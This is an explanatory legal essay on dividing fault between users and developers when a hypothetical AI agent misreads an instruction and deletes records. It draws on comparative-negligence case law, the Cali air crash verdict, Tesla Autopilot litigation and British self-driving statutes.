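Under the older rule of contributory negligence, people whose carelessness contributed to their own injury recovered nothing, even if the defendant had been far more careless. Lawyers usually trace the rule to an 1809 English case. Courts later softened it by letting a careless claimant recover in full if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident, but one side still bore the whole loss.

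The Supreme Court of California abandoned the rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). In 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles. A taxi came over a hill at about 30 miles per hour, crossed the intersection on a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found that the taxi driver had been going too fast and that Li had turned when an oncoming vehicle was dangerously close. Under the rule, she got nothing because she had also been careless.

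The Supreme Court reasoned that if liability depends on fault, people should be liable to the extent that they are at fault. It also noted that juries often ignored the old rule and awarded careless claimants a reduced sum, which made verdicts haphazard. By then, 25 states had passed statutes dividing losses by fault, and Florida's highest court had made the same change in a ruling.

The change matters a lot for ambiguous instructions, because the person who gave one could nearly always have worded it better. Under the old rule, a developer could defeat a firm's negligence claim by showing that the firm's employee had been even slightly careless in typing "clear out".

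### Pure and modified forms

In the pure form of comparative fault, which California adopted in *Li*, claimants recover their loss minus their own share of the fault:

Recovery = loss × (100% − claimant's share)

Under pure comparative fault, someone who is 90% at fault can still recover 10% of the loss. The modified form reduces recovery in the same way, but claimants whose fault passes a threshold recover nothing. Some states bar claimants whose fault equals or exceeds the defendant's, and others bar only those whose fault is greater.

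Suppose the firm spends $40,000 rebuilding its customer records and sues the developer for that money. The jury finds the firm 55% at fault and the developer 45%. Under the pure form, the firm recovers 45% of $40,000, or $18,000. Under the modified form, it recovers nothing.

The main argument for a threshold is that it seems morally wrong for the party more at fault to collect money from the party less at fault. But a threshold can also make a small difference in fault decide whether a claimant recovers anything. If the jury had put the firm's share at 49%, the firm would have recovered $20,400 under either form. At 50%, it would have recovered nothing in a state that bars claimants at equal fault. The court in *Li* thought the threshold merely moved the "lottery" of the old rule to a different place. It cited Wisconsin, where the threshold had led to numerous appeals over whether a claimant's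 fault equalled the defendant's.

The threshold could decide many disputes between users and developers. One jury assigned a driver 67% of the fault for a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* observes that a driver with that share would have collected nothing in most states. A firm in such a state has little reason to sue if it expects a jury to blame it for even slightly more than half the loss.

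### How a jury chooses the percentages

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement on apportionment lists factors for setting the shares. They include the nature of each person's risky conduct, the person's awareness of the risk or indifference to it, and the strength of the causal link between the conduct and the harm.

To apply them to the customers' $100,000, suppose the firm is close to bankruptcy, so its promise to honour the prepaid balances is worth little. The customers sue the firm and the developer for negligence, in a court that doesn't apply the usual rule against claims for purely economic loss. The customers had ignored an email the firm sent a month before the deletion, asking them to save a record of their balances.

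The jury might assign 60% of the fault to the developer, which knew that people use phrases like "clear out" loosely and still sold an agent that could permanently delete records without asking. The firm might get 30% for giving the agent that power and for its employee's wording. The customers might get 10%, because ignoring a routine email is a minor lapse and wouldn't have mattered if anyone else had been careful. They would then recover $90,000.

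Another jury could apply the same factors and reach different numbers. It might decide that a firm has a stronger duty to protect its own customers' money than a software company does, and assign the firm and the developer 45% each.

The percentages also do not carry over to another claim. The firm's share can be 30% in this case and 55% in the dispute over the $40,000, because its failure to keep a backup did more to cause its own rebuilding costs than to cause its customers' losses.

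### Who pays each share

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $60,000 and the firm pays $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the whole $90,000 from either. A defendant that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the other through a claim for contribution. The choice of rule affects the customers mainly when one defendant can't pay.

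| Rule | Firm's position | Developer's final cost | Firm's final cost | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Solvent | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several | Solvent | $60,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Several | Insolvent | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several | Insolvent | $90,000 | $0 | $90,000 |

If the firm is insolvent, someone else has to bear its $30,000 share. Several liability leaves that loss with the customers, who were least at fault. Joint and several liability puts it on the developer, whose claim against the firm for reimbursement is worthless. A compromise would split the $30,000 between the developer and the customers in proportion to their own fault, 60 to 10. The developer would then pay about $85,700 in total.

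Joint and several liability looks less fair when the solvent defendant did little wrong. If the developer were 5% at fault and the firm 85%, the developer could still have to pay $90,000. Developers of popular agents would often be in that position, because many of the businesses using their products are small and have few assets.

California's highest court faced this problem three years after *Li*, in *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978), and kept joint and several liability. One of its judges, William Clark, later complained that the court had tied liability to fault in *Li* to be fair to defendants, then ignored that fairness to compensate the injured.

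Contribution is also fairly recent. *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20* (1998), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, traces the rule against it to an English case of 1799. Florida courts followed that rule in injury cases until 1975. Before then, a claimant who disliked one wrongdoer could make that one pay everything, and the others paid nothing.

### Absent parties, employers and employees

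The jury may have to assign a share of fault to someone who isn't in court. Suppose the developer built its agent on another company's model, and the customers can't sue that company because it is abroad. The developer will argue that the model caused the misreading. If the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the model's maker and 40% to the developer, several liability reduces what the customers can collect from the developer by $20,000.

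When the Supreme Court of California adopted comparative fault, it warned that juries may find it difficult to assess fault when some responsible parties are absent, and that the assessment wouldn't bind an absent party in a later case. A second jury could therefore find the model's maker blameless, and the customers would then never recover the $20,000. The defendants who are present also have an incentive to blame the absent party.

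An employer and employee normally count as one share, because a vicariously liable employer has not committed a second wrong. The Florida federal court quoted the drafters of the Uniform Contribution Among Tortfeasors Act, who thought it fair to treat the two as a unit. Their model act divided contribution equally, regardless of degrees of fault. If the customers' $90,000 were split equally among the developer, the firm and the employee, the firm and employee would together owe $60,000. Treating them as one share reduces that to $45,000.

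Florida has divided losses by relative fault instead of equally since 1976, but a jury could still count the same mistake twice. It shouldn't assign the employee 15% for careless wording and then assign the firm another 15% for being the employer. If the firm also gave the agent excessive permissions, the jury can increase the firm's share for that.

Combining the employee's fault with the firm's also prevents the firm from avoiding a threshold by dividing its fault. Suppose the firm is 55% at fault in its claim for $40,000, with 20% for the employee's wording and 35% for having no backup. If the verdict form listed the employee separately, the firm could present itself as only 35% at fault and recover money in a state that bars claimants who are mostly to blame.

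### A careless user and a defective product

Comparing fault seems harder when the developer is strictly liable, because the developer may not have been careless. In *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978), the Supreme Court of California decided that juries should still make the comparison.

Kirk Daly was driving an Opel on a Los Angeles freeway in 1970 when it hit a metal divider. The driver's door opened, and he was thrown out and killed. His family claimed that the divider had pressed an exposed button on the door handle, and that a safer latch would have kept him in the car. The defendants presented evidence that Daly was drunk and had not worn his seat belt or locked the door. The jury found for the defendants.

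The court overturned that verdict because the jury might have treated Daly's carelessness as a complete defence. It ruled that in future cases a user's carelessness should reduce the award without eliminating it. The claimant still wouldn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer would still pay for the part of the loss that wasn't the user's fault.

Some opponents argued that sharing the loss would weaken manufacturers' incentives to make safe products. The court replied that a manufacturer can't count on the injured person being careless, since a defect may just as easily harm someone who did nothing wrong. It added that the previous law could perversely reward a manufacturer for making a defect obvious, because users who knowingly took a risk with a defective product recovered nothing. Under such a rule, the developer of an agent notorious for deleting files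 could escape liability by arguing that its users knew the risk.

The court offered a verdict form from maritime cases as a possible model. Adapted to the firm's claim against the developer, the form would have the jury decide first whether a defect in the agent contributed to the loss, and then whether the employee's carelessness also contributed. If both did, the jury would state the firm's share as a percentage and separately set the full amount of the loss. The judge would then subtract the firm's share from that amount.

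### Could an AI agent have its own line?

In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, participants blamed an AI system more than the user who had told it to make money. Jurors with the same instincts might give the agent itself a large share of the fault if the verdict form allowed it.

Suppose they gave the agent 40%, the developer 30%, the firm 20% and the customers 10%. Under several liability, the customers would collect only $50,000, because the agent couldn't pay its $40,000 and nobody else would owe it. Joint and several liability would protect them, but the developer and the firm would still have to divide the agent's share. If they did so in proportion to their own fault, the developer would pay $54,000 in total and the firm $36,000.

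Assigning the agent a share of fault that nobody pays would also undermine California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. Defendants can't avoid liability altogether by blaming the agent, so they shouldn't be able to avoid 40% of the damages that way.

*Daly* suggests a better approach. The jury in such a case considers what was wrong with the door latch, but assigns the share for the defect to the manufacturer, not to the latch. On a verdict form for an AI agent, jurors could likewise state whether the harmful step resulted from the agent's design, its permissions or the wording of its instruction, and assign each percentage to the people responsible for that part.

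To answer those questions, the jury needs to know where things went wrong. Yao argues that debates about AI liability tend to assign all liability to either the user or the developer, and have neglected comparative fault and contribution for lack of a principled way to separate the parties' roles. Yao proposes examining the interaction log, which should help a jury identify the relevant mistakes but not assign percentages to them. For example, a jury may learn from the log that the employee typed "clear out" at 9:00 and the agent chose deletion two seconds later, but not whether the employee's instruction deserves 20% or 50% of the fault.

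### The letter "R" near Cali

In 2000, a federal jury in Miami divided fault for a plane crash in which a computer followed an entry that didn't mean what its user thought. American Airlines Flight 965 was approaching Cali, Colombia, on the night of December 20, 1995, when the controller offered the pilots a more direct landing. They were running late and accepted.

The crew had already misunderstood one instruction. According to the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, the controller cleared the plane to Cali, and the captain took this to mean "direct to" Cali. He repeated the clearance in those words and added that he would report passing a beacon called Tulua, and the controller confirmed it. When the captain entered the direct route, the flight computer removed all intermediate points from its display, including Tulua. Repeating the clearance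 hadn't exposed the misunderstanding, because the captain's words could fit both readings.

The pilots then decided to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their charts identified as "R". According to the Eleventh Circuit's *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines Inc* (1999), one of them typed that letter into the computer, which displayed twelve points, starting with Romeo, a beacon about 132 miles to the northeast. The pilot selected Romeo without checking it, and the plane turned towards the mountains while continuing to descend. The crew noticed and turned back, but the plane hit a mountain before it reached the valley. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

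The computer's response matched the letter the pilot entered but not what the pilot meant by it. Honeywell supplied the computer, and Jeppesen Sanderson supplied the navigation database and the charts. The database listed Rozo under its full name, so a pilot who relied on the chart would look for it in the wrong place.

In 1999, the Eleventh Circuit held that American owed the passengers' families all their compensatory damages under the Warsaw Convention, the treaty then governing international flights, and that Florida's statute on dividing liability didn't apply. Before that ruling, American had sought contribution from its suppliers, who argued that the pilots' wilful misconduct, which an earlier judge had found, barred the claim. The federal district court let the claim proceed in 1998, partly because American was liable only for its employees' conduct and not for any fault of its own.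 The 1999 decision also overturned the finding of wilful misconduct and left that question to a jury.

After a nine-week trial, the jury found American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%, as CBS News reported in *Jury: Crash Mostly Airline's Fault*. The jury also found that the two suppliers had produced a defective product. American and its insurers had already paid victims and families about $300 million. If the percentages applied to that whole sum, Jeppesen would owe $51 million and Honeywell $24 million, but Flight International reported that further hearings would determine the actual amounts. American said it agreed with the verdict, according to Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash*.

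The three shares add up to 100%, leaving nothing for the controller or for Boeing, the plane's manufacturer. Aeronautica Civil blamed the crew for the accident, but also thought the computer's removal of the intermediate points had made it harder for them to know where they were. Boeing had developed software that kept those points on the display, but this plane didn't have it.

The verdict is evidence that a supplier can share the loss even when the user picked the wrong option from a list. The suppliers argued that the pilots could have retrieved the right beacon, much as a developer would argue that the employee could have typed "archive".

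The airline's 75% is a less reliable guide to an ordinary user's share. American had trained its pilots to verify their position by every available means and to stop descending if unsure of it. The computer had also shown them a list of possible destinations before it turned the plane. An office employee usually has no comparable training, and the agent that deleted the accounts offered no list. Both differences suggest a smaller share for the employee's side and a larger one for the developer.

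### Why divide a loss at all?

The economic argument for dividing losses is that it can give several people a reason to prevent the same accident. Suppose, as before, that an agent's misreadings cost an average of $500 per bulk deletion, a confirmation step costs $1, and clearer wording costs 10 cents. The firm bears the loss first and then sues the developer.

Under contributory negligence, a developer that expects most users to write carelessly expects to win most of these cases, so it has little reason to add the step. If it has to pay 60% of the loss, leaving the step out costs it an average of $300 per deletion. The firm bears the other $200, which is far more than the 10 cents its employee would save by writing carelessly.

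The case for sharing the loss is particularly strong for AI agents, because people often fail to notice ambiguity in their own words, however much they stand to lose. Contributory negligence would work better if everyone behaved perfectly. Any carelessness would leave the firm with the whole loss, so it would always word its instructions clearly. The developer would take care too, since it couldn't blame the firm.

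Sharing a loss can weaken the incentive to prevent it, because each party may ignore the part that others pay. A safety feature that costs $400 per deletion and prevents the entire $500 loss is worth having, but a developer that expects to pay only 60% of the loss would spend $400 to save $300.

The percentages also have to be reasonably predictable, and two judges in *Daly* doubted they could be. Justice Bernard Jefferson compared the jury's task to adding a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar and deciding what percentage of the total each represents. He thought a user's carelessness and a product's defect had no common unit, so any percentage would be a guess, and he would have made the manufacturer pay in full.

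Clark agreed that there was no measuring standard but thought the problem was just as bad when everyone had been careless. If a drunk driver, a speeding driver and a driver who ignored a stop signal collide, no one can tell from logic or experience whether they should bear 10%, 30% and 60% of the loss or some other shares. Lawyers who can't predict the percentages will also find it harder to settle cases. Clark still preferred dividing the loss to putting all of it on one party, and suggested reducing every careless claimant's damages by the same fixed percentage, such as 30%, 50% or 70%.

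A 30% discount would give the customers $70,000 however careless they had been, and lawyers on both sides would know that in advance. It would treat someone who ignored one email the same as someone who ignored ten clear warnings. It also wouldn't help the developer and the firm divide the $70,000 they owe.

The Hand formula expresses everyone's carelessness in dollars, but that doesn't supply the missing unit for comparing fault. The $1 confirmation step and the 10 cents' worth of clearer wording could each have prevented nearly the same $500 loss, so the formula gives no good reason to assign one party twice as much fault as the other. Researchers have also proposed mathematical measures of responsibility, but a jury would still have to decide which measure reflects what matters in law.

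Juries can at least recognise large differences. Two years after the Cali verdict, a Pittsburgh jury divided responsibility for the crash of USAir Flight 427, which killed 132 people. Wilcox (2002) reported in *Flight 427 crash tied to rudder* that the jury assigned 75% to Parker Hannifin, the designer of a faulty rudder component. The Cali jury had assigned the same percentage to the airline whose pilots chose the wrong beacon. It makes sense that the manufacturer's share was much larger when a part failed than when a crew misused a working computer. But nothing in either case explains why the number was 75 rather than 65, and at Cali each percentage point was worth $3 million.

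## How fault was divided in automated-vehicle crashes

Most people who use AI agents, unlike the pilots at Cali, are not trained professionals, so lawsuits over partly automated cars offer a closer comparison. The driver is usually an ordinary consumer who hands part of the driving to software and has to supervise it. In August 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to such a driver and 33% to Tesla.

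Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead with automatic steering within the lane. The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Autopilot is at Level 2, which means the driver must supervise it constantly.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo, Florida. On April 25 he was driving home with Autopilot on. Away from highways, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee sped up to 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which overrode the limit but left the automatic steering on. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

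The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

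McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later accepted that he would otherwise have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds of driving at 62 mph. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job and not the car's, but he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. Insurance Journal reported that he told the jury, "I do feel like it failed me."

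McGee's use of the accelerator raises a problem much like literal misexecution. He presumably pressed it to go faster than 45 mph, but pressing it also meant that the cruise control would no longer brake for him. The dashboard displayed a notice of this 66 seconds before the crash. The court describes only one later alert, a visual one 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency brake, a separate feature.

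Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that no car in existence would have stopped while its driver was "telling it to 'go.'" Tesla treated pressing the accelerator as an instruction with only one meaning, but a driver who presses it could just as easily mean "go faster, but still don't hit anything".

### What each side argued

Tesla blamed McGee alone because he was speeding and looking away from the road despite plenty of warnings. Each time a driver turns on the automatic steering, a message says to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The owner's manual restricted the feature to fully attentive drivers on highways and limited-access roads. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, citing tests of that year's most advanced models.

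The victims' lawyers did not need to show that McGee had been careful. They argued that Autopilot encourages complacency, and that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had made this worse by overstating what Autopilot could do. They also said the design lacked geofencing to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking good enough to respond to hazards outside the car's lane.

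Geofencing was probably their best example, because Tesla's own manual described where drivers should use the feature, yet the software let them use it elsewhere. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, recommended that six carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla did not reply, though it says the federal car-safety regulator later rejected the recommendations.

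The car's records showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned it. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla could use these records to show that McGee kept ignoring warnings, while the victims' lawyers could use them to show that the company had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting his access.

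The developer of an AI agent could be in a similar position. Suppose its logs record an employee approving every request within half a second. The employee is being careless, but the developer also has evidence that its confirmation step isn't working for this user.

The victims' lawyers had more trouble with causation. One of their experts, Alan Moore, acknowledged that McGee could have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot. Another, Mary Cummings, thought McGee had expected the car to make up for his inattention, but she had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 7% of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

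The jury nevertheless found that both McGee's negligence and a defect in the car had caused the harm. The reported verdict doesn't separate the alleged defects, so a carmaker can't tell from it whether adding geofencing alone would have been enough.

### From 33% to $243 million

According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, the jury valued the losses of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla owed 33% of each:

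33% × $59 million = $19.47 million

33% × $70 million = $23.1 million

Tesla's share of the compensation was therefore $42.57 million. The other $86.43 million was McGee's share, but he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims for a confidential sum. If he paid them less than his share, they couldn't collect the difference from Tesla, as they could have under joint and several liability.

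The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The jurors could award these only if they found clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. They did not reduce the punitive damages to reflect McGee's share of the fault. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million in total, almost three times McGee's share of the compensation, even though the jury considered him twice as responsible. Before the trial, Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

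Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so they had no fault to reduce their awards. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states. Marquette Law School observes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, which makes *Benavides* unusual.

The same difference would affect lawsuits over AI agents. A patient harmed because an agent deleted allergy records would be in much the same position as Angulo, while the position of a hospital suing the developer over its own losses would be closer to McGee's.

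### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and the case still appeared to be pending in early December.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the verdict punishes the company for adding a safety feature, since nobody would have called the car defective for lacking geofencing if it had no Autopilot to restrict. They also point out that Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made the product. Extra safeguards can also add risk. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may sometimes brake for nothing and be hit from behind.

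The risk of unexpected braking is a stronger objection to the extra braking than to geofencing, because preventing drivers from turning on Autopilot on a country road doesn't make the car brake unexpectedly. Tesla also claims in its motion that the experts identified no comparable 2019 car with all the proposed features, but some cars could still have had one or two of them.

The argument about punishing innovation is harder to answer, but it depends on the assumption that adding a feature doesn't change how drivers behave. The federal car-safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and the amount of control it had over the car encouraged drivers to be more confident in it. A feature that takes over part of a task can make people worse at the rest of it. If it does, its maker has a reason to add safeguards that a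 simpler product wouldn't need.

The business groups reject the claim that Tesla should have given better warnings, arguing that nobody needs a warning about the danger of running a stop sign while looking for a phone. That danger is obvious, but it was less obvious which of the car's protections still worked while McGee had his foot on the accelerator. Tesla says its warnings covered that too.

The victims have an important advantage on appeal because the jury has already weighed the evidence. To win outright, Tesla has to show that no reasonable jury could have decided against it. As a fallback, Tesla has asked for a new trial, arguing that Musk's predictions, other accidents and a dispute over crash data prejudiced the jury.

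The punitive damages seem more likely to be overturned. Florida's highest court has allowed such damages only against manufacturers whose disregard for human life is equivalent to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Tesla does not fit that description because it followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less at fault than McGee. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another case about Autopilot, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it.

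Even if the Eleventh Circuit allows punitive damages, it may reduce them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The business groups would apply it only to Tesla's share. Otherwise, they argue, a company that is 1% at fault for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They also argue that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to roughly the compensation Tesla owes.

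| Possible result | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court upholds the whole award | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| The cap is three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages may only equal Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
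| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla. They want the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A Florida bill that would have limited carmakers' liability for driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026.

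The dispute over crash data continued after the verdict. Tesla said in its August 2025 motion that the court had already rejected the claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. In October, according to Electrek, the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher had recovered data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. A person harmed by an AI agent may likewise depend on the developer's interaction log without knowing whether it is complete.

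### Two trials that Tesla won

Tesla had won two earlier trials, both in California in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu said that Autopilot had made her Model S veer into the median of a Los Angeles street in 2019, injuring her face. She sued for negligence, fraud and breach of contract (Nayak and Schneider, 2023, *Driver who claimed Tesla's Autopilot caused a crash*). The jury awarded her nothing. According to CarExpert, jurors later said that a distracted driver was to blame and that Tesla had clearly explained the car couldn't drive itself.

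The second trial concerned a crash that killed a driver named Lee. The plaintiffs' lawyer told jurors that "Autopilot went crazy" and made the car swerve because of a manufacturing defect, according to Fortune (2023). Tesla's lawyer replied that the wheel could have turned so far, so quickly, only if Lee or someone else in the car had helped to turn it. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reported that the jury found no manufacturing defect, by nine votes to three.

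McGee's distraction alone cannot explain why the Florida case ended differently, since jurors thought the driver in Hsu's crash was distracted too. One likely reason is that Hsu sought damages for a crash in her own car, while the Florida victims had been standing beside a parked car. The Florida jurors could blame the driver for most of the harm and still award the victims a large sum from Tesla.

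The legal theory probably mattered too. Lee's side had to prove that the car had malfunctioned, and Tesla had another explanation for the swerve. The Florida plaintiffs could accept Tesla's statement that Autopilot had worked as designed and argue that the design was the problem. Someone harmed because an AI agent followed an instruction too literally would also have to argue that the design was at fault.

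These explanations are plausible, but three trials are too few to test them. The juries heard different evidence about different crashes, under the laws of two states.

### Settlements and a crash in Texas

Tesla has settled most of the other prominent cases, so nobody knows how juries would have divided the fault. In one, a Model S travelling at about 70 mph with Autopilot on hit a fire engine on a California highway in February 2023. The fire engine was parked across the lane at the scene of an earlier accident. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother Caleb.

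The brother's side claimed that Tesla had misled customers as well as sold them a defective car. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. Tesla settled in September 2026, shortly before the jury trial. The ruling may have led Tesla to settle, as 凤凰网 says, but the terms are confidential, and the Florida verdict had also given Tesla a good reason to avoid juries.

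In June 2026, Tesla settled a case over a pedestrian's death that involved Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system than Autopilot. No jury appears to have reached a verdict on Autopilot since *Benavides*.

In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. McGee never pressed his more than 20% of the way, and both sides in his case agreed that Autopilot was still working to some degree.

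The Texas driver's action is better evidence that a person had taken over from the software. The equivalent for an AI agent would be an employee who stops the agent and deletes the accounts by hand. An employee who only tells the agent to "hurry up" has taken over very little, and a developer shouldn't be able to treat those words as permission to skip a safety check.

### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

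McGee's victims waited more than six years for a verdict, and the appeal could reduce their award. Britain has tried to avoid such delays by deciding in advance who is responsible when a car drives itself. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) describes two statutes that do this.

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the carmaker or the software developer. Suppose a self-driving car injures a cyclist, whose losses come to £200,000. The cyclist can collect that sum without proving what was wrong with the software or waiting for the insurer and the carmaker to resolve their dispute, which could take years.

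The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with criminal responsibility. A person in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself is a "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light, an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the carmaker or software developer, is responsible. The user still has other duties, such as making sure the car is insured and passengers wear seat belts. If nobody in the car is supposed to supervise it, the company is fully accountable for driving offences.

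Under these rules, companies must also share safety data with insurers and public authorities. That would help insurers establish what went wrong and make disputes like the one over McGee's crash data less likely.

The British system would not have moved responsibility from McGee to Tesla. It generally covers cars at Level 3 and above, and he was using a Level 2 system that needed his constant supervision. A clear legal line helps the people it protects, but many accidents happen when a user believes the software is doing more than it is. Responsibility can also be hard to assign during a handover. The British system lets a car return control to its user only with enough time or warning.

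There is also little evidence yet of how well the system works. Cars of this kind were not yet in use on British roads when Soder and colleagues wrote in April 2025.

### Classifying AI agents by autonomy

Soder and colleagues propose a similar system for AI agents, with five levels of autonomy. They would classify an agent by how broad its tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can use. As the user's control decreases, more of the liability would move to the developer.

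| Level | What the agent does | Who is mainly liable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Performs narrow tasks under close supervision | The user |
| 3–4 | Makes more advanced decisions | Responsibility begins to move to developers and those who integrate the agent |
| 5 | Decides on and completes tasks with minimal human involvement | Developers and providers bear more |

Courts would still decide what counts as reasonable care, and the levels are meant to help them. Soder and colleagues suggest that strict liability might suit Level 5 agents, because some risk would remain however careful everyone was. Strict liability might not apply to a Level 4 agent if built-in checks, such as requiring approval for payments, reduced the danger enough.

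The proposal has a sensible basis, since a user who cannot see or stop an agent's actions shouldn't bear all the liability for them. It could also improve product design, because a stricter standard for highly autonomous agents would give developers a reason to let users approve plans, watch the agent work and stop it in an emergency.

But the boundary between levels is important and unsettled. In one part of the proposal, responsibility starts to shift at Level 3. In another, users remain "in charge" up to Level 3, and liability moves away from them only at Levels 4 and 5. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that measuring autonomy is an open research problem.

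A single automation level may not be enough to describe the agent that deleted the inactive accounts. The employee decided when the agent should start, but the agent decided which accounts to delete and how. It might have needed approval to send an email but not to erase a customer's record. The firm could also change the agent's permissions from one day to the next. A court would learn more by asking who controlled the deletion than by assigning one level to the whole product.

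Soder and colleagues list the ability to work from underspecified goals among the features that make software an agent. The less a user specifies, the more the agent has to decide. If a court measured autonomy by how much the agent decided in a particular task, an employee who typed "sort out the accounts" could end up less liable than one who typed three careful sentences. Courts could avoid this by assessing autonomy from the agent's design and permissions, and considering separately whether the user worded the instruction carefully enough.

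Soder and colleagues recognise that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected someone else to pay for the damage. They would therefore keep a duty on users to choose and supervise agents sensibly, even at Level 5. They also ask whether a user should have written a better prompt or a developer should have built an agent that handles ambiguity better, but an agent's level of autonomy isn't enough to decide this.

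Developers could also exploit the system if it classified agents by how many checks they have instead of whether people can use them. An agent that asked for approval 5,000 times a year would appear to leave its user in control, although hardly anyone would read the requests. McGee's car gave him repeated warnings, but they didn't keep his attention on the road.

Britain also requires authorities to approve a self-driving car before anyone can use it on the road. AI agents have no comparable approval system, so a firm choosing one has to rely more on its own tests and on what the developer says.

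### Steering a car and giving an instruction

The car cases are most relevant to AI agents when they concern what a supplier knew about its users. Tesla knew where it wanted people to use Autopilot and had records of McGee using it carelessly. A developer may know that people write "clear out" when they mean "archive", and that some users approve everything. In both situations, the supplier can argue that the user ignored the instructions, and the user can reply that the supplier had good reason to expect this.

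The comparison is weaker for judging the user. McGee ignored a speed limit and a stop sign, so nobody has to debate whether a careful driver would have stopped. An employee who types an ambiguous instruction has usually broken no comparable rule. A jury would have to decide how carefully an ordinary person writes to software, with few accepted standards to guide it. McGee's 67% is therefore a poor starting point for the employee's share, which should often be lower.

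A car's controls are also less ambiguous than words. A steering wheel works in much the same way in every car, while the same word can mean "archive" in one office and "delete" in another. Even the dispute over the meaning of McGee's accelerator concerned a few known functions. A sentence can be misunderstood in far more ways, so a developer can't list them all in a manual.

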